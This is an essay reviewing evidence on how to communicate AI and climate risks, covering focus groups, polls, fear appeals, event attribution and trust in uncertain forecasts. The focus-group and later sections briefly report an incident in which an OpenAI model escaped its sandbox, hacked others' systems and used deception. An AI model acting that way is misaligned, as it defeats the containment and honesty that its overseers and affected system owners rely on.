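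The choice of message may be more about limited time and space than about worry. A leaflet has room for only one opening sentence, and a politician may give a campaigner only five minutes. Even if mentioning extinction doesn't undermine a campaigner's case, opening with it can lose the reader's attention.

### When the warning comes with an example

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups held in the summer of 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script, so researchers could see which parts they liked. The script began with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, then covered catastrophic risks and finally proposed laws.

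In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script's reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. People may have wondered why anyone would build something they thought could be catastrophic, or suspected that the warnings were meant to advertise how powerful the products were.

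Before the second round, in August, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox (a closed testing environment), hacked others' systems and used deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

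If the incident caused the change, it did so by making a catastrophe seem more likely, not closer in place or time. It gave people a real example of something they had known only from films, and several of them mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. We would expect such an example to have this effect if people discount loss of control mainly because they doubt it could happen.

However, Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the comparison isn't an experiment. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may by itself have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Focus groups are also small, and one persuasive participant can influence the rest.

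The argument that AI makes people dumber failed in a way familiar from climate surveys, where people also place the harm on others. People who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, but concern about its effects on children was widespread. Harm to other people still troubled them when those people were children, which may be part of the reason messages about children did so well in the October 2025 test.

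Participants' views on policy depended much less on the warnings. In the first round, they supported six proposals whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

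A campaigner who only needs people to support safety laws may not have to persuade them about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly expect public anger about chatbots and suicide to lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also protect people against catastrophes. They accept that the anger could easily lead only to narrower rules, such as age limits for chatbots. It is a separate question whether campaigners who lead with nearby harms are being candid about their reasons.

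In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 Americans between 31 March and 2 April, 75% already wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. Campaigners therefore have more to gain from making AI a higher priority for these people than from winning more support for regulation. Focus groups that spend an evening discussing only AI can't show how to raise its priority.

### September 2026

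People read a headline in seconds and finish a focus group in an evening, but public opinion may respond to weeks of news, like the coverage Americans saw in September 2026. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic that month over concerns that the technology could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. In a poll that month, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

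If people dismissed extinction warnings, concern should have stayed flat. Testing this requires polls that asked the same question before and after the warnings, because different wording can change the results a lot. For example, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought in late May and early June that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. On 16 September, Common Dreams reported a figure of 63% in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The difference doesn't show that concern rose by 36 points, because "could" is a much weaker claim than "likely".

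The best comparison over a short period comes from the polls that Ipsos conducts for Reuters. In August, 36% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. In the poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% did, the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll has a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

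√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

which is larger than the three-point rise. Concern probably did go up, but the change could be chance.

Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life changed even less between March and late September. Quinnipiac University (2026) had already found more concern than excitement about AI in the March poll, when a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

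Answers to YouGov's question about extinction changed much more, but over a much longer period. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reports that 36% of Americans were concerned in late 2024 that AI might end the human race, down ten points from spring 2023. By September 2026, YouGov found this concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Concern must have risen considerably among the public as a whole, unless hardly any moderates were concerned. Some or all of the rise could have come before September.

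| Question | Before | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same in March 2026 | 53% |
| Concerned that AI could end the human race (YouGov) | 36% in late 2024 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The difference between the questions makes sense, because a warning about extinction should change people's views on extinction more than their views on AI at work or on their phones. The Reuters and Quinnipiac questions may therefore understate the effect of the warnings, while YouGov's question covers too long a period to isolate that effect.

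There is less British evidence, but it points the same way. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after that week's warnings. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75% were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, which left limited room for more people to become concerned about this outcome. However, only 29% were very concerned, so the warnings could still have made mildly worried people more worried.

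Concern about some of AI's effects was also growing before September. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August that young adults were becoming more concerned. TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* reported that 71% of Americans in the same June survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. But the overall balance between concern and excitement had hardly changed in a year, since about half of both Republicans and Democrats were already more concerned than excited in June 2025. Gradually rising worry about jobs could explain part of a three-point change between August and September, but probably not all of it in so short a time.

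It is less clear how worry about losing control of AI had been changing. In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues described it as steady at around 60% in various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, where two of Trippenbach's team work. A real drop that large would be hard to reconcile with the other polls, so the 67% and 36% probably come from differently worded questions.

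Even if the September rise is real, the warnings may not have caused it. News of the escaped OpenAI agents was circulating at the same time, and the focus groups suggest that a concrete incident can persuade people who are unmoved by warnings. The warnings were also unusual. A researcher who gives up a job at a leading AI company to issue a warning sacrifices more than an executive who warns about a product and keeps selling it. The September rise is therefore weak evidence about what a campaign group's leaflet would achieve.

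September's polls count against the claim that people reflexively reject any mention of their own deaths, which is the strongest version of the case against extinction messages. After weeks of such messages, 55% of Americans in the Reuters poll welcomed slower AI development and 13% opposed it. In another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

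But Trippenbach and colleagues' main claim is about mobilisation, and the September polls mostly measured concern and opinions on policy. Jain's survey of 3,008 voters shows that people can think AI will probably wipe out humanity without making it a top issue. In the survey, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not name AI as one of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did. So about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else and 6% of voters overall.

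Those last two percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be several points larger. Even so, about nine in ten of the voters who thought AI extinction was likely put two other issues first. Some may have said "likely" without meaning it seriously, and others may have thought that politicians could do nothing. Either way, a message could convince millions more people that AI might kill everyone and hardly change what they vote on. The survey took place before September, so repeating both questions would most directly test whether the warnings changed priorities as well as beliefs.

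Extinction warnings might also work by reaching politicians directly, without mobilising the public. The LessWrong post argues against using them to build public pressure but credits ControlAI, a small campaign group, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. In the United States, Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen called in September for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Politicians have staff to look into an unfamiliar risk and can act on it even if none of their voters rank it first, so a theme that comes last in a test of the general public might still be the right one to use with legislators.

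### AI at the end of the road

Data centres bring AI physically close to people, which messages cannot do. In a 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Opposition this strong is unusual in surveys about AI, where many people choose the milder answer.

People have also acted on it. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centre projects in 2026, and their number more than doubled in the first three months of the year. Town halls have had to move meetings outdoors to fit everyone. Community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

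The dollar figures are a less precise measure of public feeling than they seem. Project Jupiter, a proposed data centre in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would cost $165 billion, more than all the projects that opponents stalled in 2025 combined. A few very large projects could account for most of either total, so the number of local groups is a better guide to how many communities object.

The post contrasts this with PauseAI, an international group that campaigns about extinction. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and, according to the post, stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march, which favours the petition in this comparison. But 1,800 is a lot of people for a small town, and London has millions of residents who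 could have marched.

A data centre differs from human extinction in many ways besides being closer, so closeness may not explain why people respond more strongly to it. The harms are familiar, such as higher electricity bills, pressure on water supplies and constant noise. Residents can direct their anger at a particular company, and the planning decision has a date. Local officials can refuse permission, and a few hundred angry residents can realistically persuade them to. Someone in the same town who fears extinction has no equivalent local decision to influence. People might respond just as strongly to a proposed quarry or waste incinerator. If so, opposition to data centres is better evidence about local planning disputes than about attitudes to AI.

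Closeness can also bring benefits that weaken opposition. In Doña Ana County, supporters of Project Jupiter sent residents flyers that promised well-paid careers and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. Someone who hopes for one of those jobs may care more about the project because it is nearby but still want it to go ahead.

A clean test would compare similar places with and without a planned data centre, and ask residents about AI in general as well as about the building. If living near a planned site raised concern about AI risk, residents there should become more worried about loss of control or misuse, not only about their bills. But they might instead be satisfied if the company moved the project to another county and trained the same models there.

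Opposition to data centres also seems to mobilise many people without being the main issue they vote on, since voters rate it well below the economy or the war in Iran. A few hundred determined residents can still defeat a local project. National AI laws are harder to win that way, because the people who stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania have no particular reason to campaign again when Congress debates safety testing.

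## What do these strategies cost in accuracy and trust?

Campaigners can make a risk feel closer without saying anything false, but the easiest ways to do so mislead people in some way. A flood warning can be accurate for a town but wrong for most homes in it, and a warning with a date can look foolish once the date has passed. Frightening messages persuade people on average, especially when they come with advice on what to do, so fear is less of a problem than its critics suggest. Admitting uncertainty reduces trust very little if the communicator gives a range of numbers. The hardest strategy to defend is campaigning about jobs or children when the organisers mainly fear extinction.

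### Will it happen here?

"Climate change will flood your home" is a stronger message than "climate change will cause more floods", but it is false for most people. If only the two lowest of ten homes on a hillside street often flood, a council that sent this warning to all ten would mislead the other eight households. They might buy flood barriers they don't need, or see from a flood map that the council was wrong about their homes and ignore its next warning.

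Campaigners can fairly reply that floods also affect people whose homes stay dry, for example by closing schools or raising insurance premiums, but they can name those effects directly. "Floods will close the road to the hospital more often" is still a local message, and it may be true for the whole street.

Local messages can also make a problem look smaller than it is. The effects of climate change in Manchester are mild compared with the heat that people in South Asia will face. Someone in Manchester who hears only about local effects may judge their own risk accurately but greatly underestimate the risk to people elsewhere.

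A campaigner who tells every worker that AI will take their job has the same problem as the council, since nobody knows which jobs will be lost and many people will keep theirs.

### Blaming a disaster on climate change

Local campaigners often start from a recent disaster, so they need to know whether climate change contributed to it. Scientists study this through event attribution. They define the event, such as three days above 35°C in a particular region. Then they use weather records and climate models to estimate the yearly chance of such an event in today's climate and in a climate without human greenhouse gas emissions.

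Suppose the chance is 10% a year now and would have been 2% without the emissions. Then

probability ratio = 10% / 2% = 5

attributable fraction = 1 − (2% / 10%) = 80%.

It would be accurate to say that climate change made the heatwave five times as likely, but not that the heatwave could not have happened without it. Such heatwaves would still have come about once every 50 years, instead of once every ten. The 80% means that about four in five heatwaves of this kind are extra ones, not that climate change supplied 80% of the heat or caused 80% of the deaths.

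Scientists can also estimate how much hotter emissions made the heatwave. If an equally rare heatwave would have peaked at 36°C without the emissions and this one peaked at 38°C, the emissions added two degrees. A campaigner might describe this heatwave as "five times as likely" and a sceptic as "two degrees hotter", and both would be correct. Neither number measures the damage, which also depends on factors such as how many frail people live alone in top-floor flats.

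Scientists can attribute some kinds of weather to climate change more confidently than others. They are most confident about heatwaves, because temperature records are long and climate models simulate temperature well. They are often fairly confident about heavy rain, because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. Droughts are harder to attribute because they depend on evaporation and water use as well as rain. For hurricanes, scientists can say more about how climate change affected the rainfall than about whether the storm would have formed without it. Tornadoes and hailstorms are harder still, because they are too small for most climate models to simulate and the records are incomplete.

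Sometimes researchers find no clear influence of climate change on a disaster because the records are too short, which doesn't prove that it played no part. But a campaigner who blames every disaster on climate change with equal confidence will sometimes be wrong, and critics will remember those cases. Campaigners who stick to heat and heavy rain give up some dramatic pictures but still have plenty of disasters to talk about.

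### Deadlines and failed predictions

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Some journalists and campaigners shortened this to having twelve years left to save the planet, which made a deadline for cutting emissions to meet one target sound like the date of a catastrophe. Someone who took the slogan literally could decide in 2031 that the scientists had been wrong, or that it was now too late to do anything.

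AI forecasts have the same problem. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, gained short-term media attention without necessarily engaging the public. A scenario describes one way events could go, but people who know only the title may count it as a failed prediction if 2027 passes quietly.

How much a quiet year should damage a forecaster's reputation depends on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a disaster by 2030, and a listener thinks it equally likely that this is right and that the true chance is only 1%. If no disaster happens, the listener should put the probability that the forecaster was right at

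(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 45%,

which is hardly lower than before. If the forecaster had said 95%, the 0.80 would become 0.05 and the answer would be about 5%. Repetition matters too. After five separate 20% warnings and no disasters, the listener's trust should fall from 50% to about 26%, so people who get tired of alarms aren't simply being irrational. They may also lose trust faster than this if they remember the date and forget the 20%.

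The closest experimental evidence is about vaccines rather than climate deadlines or AI forecasts. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which a government representative told people how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked. Acknowledging uncertainty did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When people then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the representative had said, trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard the representative acknowledge uncertainty.

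That announcement was too optimistic, whereas a failed warning is too pessimistic, and people may forgive pessimism more easily. Still, the result supports stating the uncertainty before the date arrives. Gretton and Mastroianni also report that reminding people of changes in Covid-19 advice could lower experts' credibility, but less so if people had first read that such changes are expected and show scientific progress.

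There is a good case for keeping some dates in warnings. Governments need dates to plan a power grid, and nobody can check a forecast without one. A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it. These arguments favour deadlines for action that state the target they serve. For example, the temperature in 2031 won't make the statement "Emissions must fall by 45% by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C" false.

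### Do frightening messages backfire?

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat and its consequences. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

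| Fear appeals | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With assurance that people can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without that assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending something people do repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
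| Very frightening instead of moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. They also found no benefit from making a moderately frightening message more frightening, although they had only 21 samples for this comparison. Exaggerating a threat that is already alarming therefore makes a campaigner's message less accurate and probably no more effective.

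The results on behaviour are more awkward for honest campaigners. Messages that stressed both the severity of the harm and people's own risk changed what people did (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.63), while messages that stressed only severity had no clear effect (−0.08 to 0.42). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. But if it is real, campaigners have a reason to exaggerate people's own risk, for example by telling the eight households on the hill that they will flood.

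Climate change and AI differ from the usual subjects of this research. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. A smoker can remove much of the danger by quitting, but no individual can stop climate change or an AI company. The figures for messages with and without assurance also come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

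*Threatening communication*, a rival meta-analysis, included only the six experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and the assurance that people could do something about it. In these, describing a threat changed behaviour only when people had strong reason to think they could act on it (d = 0.31). Both analyses support including advice, but their results conflict on whether fear has any effect without it.

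Good advice about AI is hard to give. A campaigner can truthfully say that writing to a representative is easy and that politicians notice letters. Promising that one letter will make humanity safer would make the message more persuasive, but the promise would be false.

The best-known evidence that dire warnings backfire comes from Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon*. They argued that terrible news about the climate threatens people's belief in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the news.

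The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In one, 97 students at Berkeley read an article that began with facts about global warming and ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they strongly believed in a just world. Those who read about solutions were more open to accepting that global warming is real.

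In the other experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences, and about half of them were given sentences such as "justice always prevails". Everyone then watched a video of innocent children in danger from global warming. Those given the sentences about justice were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. Since everyone saw the same video, the experiment tested the effect of the sentences, not whether a frightening video is worse than no video.

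With about 22 people in each group, the margin of error on d is roughly 0.6, so only a large effect would have been distinguishable from chance. The original researchers later accepted this criticism. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed new versions with 6,860 people in total. Until large replications support it, the 2011 result is a weak reason to avoid frightening messages.

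In the 63-country trial, a bleak account of climate change seemed to lower policy support among people who were already doubtful, so frightening messages may backfire with that group. Even when they don't backfire, hopeful messages may be a better choice. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), researchers tested 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 Americans and found that positive messages drove collective action.

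### Distress and fatalism

A persuasive message can also harm its audience. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Affect and emotions as drivers of climate change perception and action*, which summarizes a research review for campaigners, warns that intense climate anxiety may reduce well-being. It recommends that messages about threats also build "constructive hope" by describing feasible solutions and how people can contribute to them.

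Distress doesn't always stop people from acting. Researchers who ran the 63-country trial write in Scientific American that distress, anger and anxiety about the climate are associated with more climate action in some circumstances. As with anger about AI, this association doesn't show that upsetting people makes them act. *Can you picture it* (2025) cites research in which fear encouraged people to talk about climate change and to live more sustainably. More conversation would be a gain because most Americans rarely discuss the subject.

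Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will help. In an article for the website Resilience, researchers from the trial imagine someone reasoning that if everyone is doomed, it doesn't matter whether they vote or buy a Hummer. The researchers write that this is "pretty much" what they found. This overstates the result, because the trial didn't measure hopelessness, and tiredness could also explain the drop in tree planting.

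Grist reports a Yale survey in which 14% of Americans thought it was too late to do anything about climate change. The survey can't show whether frightening messages caused this belief, but campaigners shouldn't encourage it, because it is false. Even if it is too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, each extra bit of warming does further damage, so preventing it still helps.

The distinction is harder to keep for AI. A campaigner who thinks that an AI takeover would kill everyone can't honestly promise that people could limit the damage afterwards. They can say that nobody has yet built an AI that could take over, and that governments could still regulate the companies trying to build one.

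### One story and the true rate

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories of present-day harm that vividly illustrate the risks of AI, "regardless of how common they may be". They base this on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of an example. Their main example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that his case may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are.

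A single case can't show how common a harm is, and with a very popular product even many cases may not. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and nine in every 100,000 of them, or 45,000 people, die by suicide each year for unrelated reasons. Journalists could find hundreds who had talked to the chatbot shortly before they died, even if it had no effect on anyone. If it caused another 50 deaths, or another 5,000, the news stories might look much the same. To find the true number, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot.

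Misjudging how often something happens can lead to bad decisions. Parents may forbid a chatbot that helps their child with homework and overlook bullying at school. Politicians may spend their limited time on the harm with the most memorable victim. Campaigners also risk losing trust when someone looks up the real rate. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns about immediate harms could provoke opponents to dismiss AI risk as a moral panic. That charge is easier to believe when a campaign relies on people overestimating a harm.

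A vivid case, if well documented, is legitimate proof that something is possible, which matters when people doubt that it could ever happen. The OpenAI model that escaped from its testing environment was useful evidence for this reason, however rare such escapes are. A company that could prevent a teenager's death at little expense should also do so without waiting for statistics.

People arguably think about AI too little, but a story that makes them think about it more may replace that mistake with another. A parent who now overestimates the danger of chatbots to teenagers doesn't understand the risk of losing control of AI any better. Similarly, graphs of whether a lake froze each winter make warming easier to notice but lead many people to see a sudden change that isn't in the data.

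Campaigners can reduce the loss of accuracy and trust by adding a sentence on frequency, such as "We don't know how often this happens, and companies should have to find out." They can then keep the story while being honest that the frequency is unknown, and give people a reason to support compulsory reporting of incidents.

### Talking about jobs and meaning extinction

Suppose a parent signs a petition to protect children from chatbots and later learns that its organisers were mainly trying to prevent an AI takeover. She may feel used, even if she agrees with all of it. Critics could tell other parents that child safety was a pretext, which would hurt the organisers and perhaps other groups that work only on child safety.

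Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in the AI safety community to act. But hardly anyone who sees a leaflet about chatbots will have read their paper.

Mentioning jobs first is not deceptive in itself. A doctor who wants a patient to give up smoking may begin with the patient's cough and mention lung cancer later. Leaving out the cancer risk would be harder to defend, and denying it when the patient asked would be a lie. A fair test for a campaign is whether its organisers would be comfortable if the audience knew their main reason for running it.

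Even an honest campaign may lead to laws that target the wrong risk. The measures people demand after a chatbot harms a child overlap only partly with those that would protect against losing control of AI.

| Measure | Harm to children or workers | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Could protect children | Little or no help |
| Retraining for workers who lose their jobs | Could help those workers | No help |
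| Safety testing before release | Helps if testers look for harmful conversations | Helps if testers look for dangerous abilities, but may come too late if a system escapes before release |
| Liability for damage | Gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and compensates victims | Weaker, because a catastrophe could cost more than a company owns, and nobody could sue after extinction |
| Independent audits and whistleblower protection | Could expose problems that a company has hidden | Could do the same if auditors can examine unreleased systems |

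Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by narrow harms will also cover larger ones. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting political agenda, but they call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction. They also warn that symbolic measures could pacify the public, in which case a campaign about children could leave people less interested in AI safety than before.

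The reply that nearby harms are real and deserve attention anyway is a good one, but it suits some harms better than others. The deaths of particular teenagers are real, whatever their number. Mass unemployment was still a forecast when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, with American unemployment at 4.2%. They also cite a German study that found no sizeable effect of AI on workers' well-being or mental health between 2000 and 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. A campaigner who avoids mentioning extinction because it is speculative, but presents mass unemployment as a fact, is no more accurate as a result.

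Headlines about extinction don't seem to make people care less about AI's immediate harms, so campaigners can usually mention both. They could open with harms to children, say plainly that they also fear extinction, and ask for testing that covers both. Some readers might stop at the mention of extinction, but only after reading about the harms to children.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

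Many communicators worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit they aren't sure. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single number, while others also saw a range or a sentence saying that the number was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

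Across the four experiments, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number (d = −0.15) and made almost no difference to trust in the people who produced it (d = −0.03). The vague sentence lowered both kinds of trust more (d = −0.55 for the number and −0.21 for its source). People reacted in much the same way to all three subjects, including global temperature. In another experiment, on migration figures, participants' prior views on immigration didn't change how they responded to uncertainty.

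van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment took part. Some saw that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and others saw 3.9% without the range. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much.

People should rely less on an uncertain number, so a small loss of trust in it is not a bad thing. The word "estimated" on its own did not lower trust, but people who read it didn't think the number was less certain. Campaigners who write that AI "could" end humanity may similarly think they have conveyed their uncertainty when readers haven't noticed it.

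A range of 3.7% to 4.1% is narrow, and it describes the present. Forecasts about climate damage or AI are much less certain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) partly tested such cases in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34% as well. Even this wide range lowered trust in the number only slightly and did not affect trust in its source. A second study with 2,309 people in the UK found a similarly small effect when the numbers were projections of future deaths.

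However, Kerr and colleagues cite an American study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of Covid-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, in several studies, 25% to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The small average effects may therefore hide opposite reactions.

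Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from disagreement among experts, and Gretton and Mastroianni note that people often react badly to disagreement. In one study, conflicting findings about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists, and trust fell more when researchers or evidence disagreed than when one source changed its advice. A campaigner who reports that some experts expect catastrophe and others think it very unlikely may therefore lose more trust than a statistician who gives a margin of error. Hiding the disagreement would be riskier still, because anyone can find a well-known scientist on the other side within minutes.

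### Who gives the warning

People judge a warning partly by what the messenger stands to gain. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which messengers lost credibility when they gave a range instead of a single number for the side effects of an acne medicine. When the range was fairly narrow, a pharmaceutical company still lost credibility but a local doctor did not. The same honest statement can apparently hurt a company's credibility more than that of someone whom people see as independent.

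Independence and fairness seem to help scientists earn trust. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a study of seven European countries, recommends making scientists more visible and emphasising their independence. It found that people who distrusted scientists also appealed to evidence, so telling them to "trust the science" is unlikely to win them over. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a large American experiment, cites a study in which people credited scientists with more expertise when they presented both sides of an argument. It also cites evidence that messages tailored to American conservatives didn't change their trust in scientists.

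Gretton and Mastroianni cite research by Aklin and Urpelainen in which greater expert consensus raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion. A joint statement signed by scientists and the heads of AI companies might likewise strike some readers as overwhelming agreement and others as collusion.

Campaigners have less claim to neutrality than statisticians or doctors, because people know they are arguing for a cause. The experiments on ranges mostly tested official figures and news articles, so the finding that giving a range loses little trust may not apply to campaign leaflets. Presenting both sides might help campaigners more than scientists, since people don't expect it of campaigners, but this needs testing.

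AI companies have the most obvious conflict of interest. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. They found that 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A warning from one of these companies is hard to interpret because it could be a sincere admission against the company's interests, an advertisement for how powerful its product is, or an attempt to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In the focus groups in summer 2026, executives' warnings did little to persuade conservatives.

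The warnings may still be true. The companies' staff know more than almost anyone about what their systems can do, so dismissing them because of who pays them would mean ignoring useful evidence. But listeners have good reason to look for actions that go against the company's commercial interest, such as delaying a product or letting outsiders publish the results of their tests. A campaigner who quotes an executive's warning would do well to add what the company has done about it.
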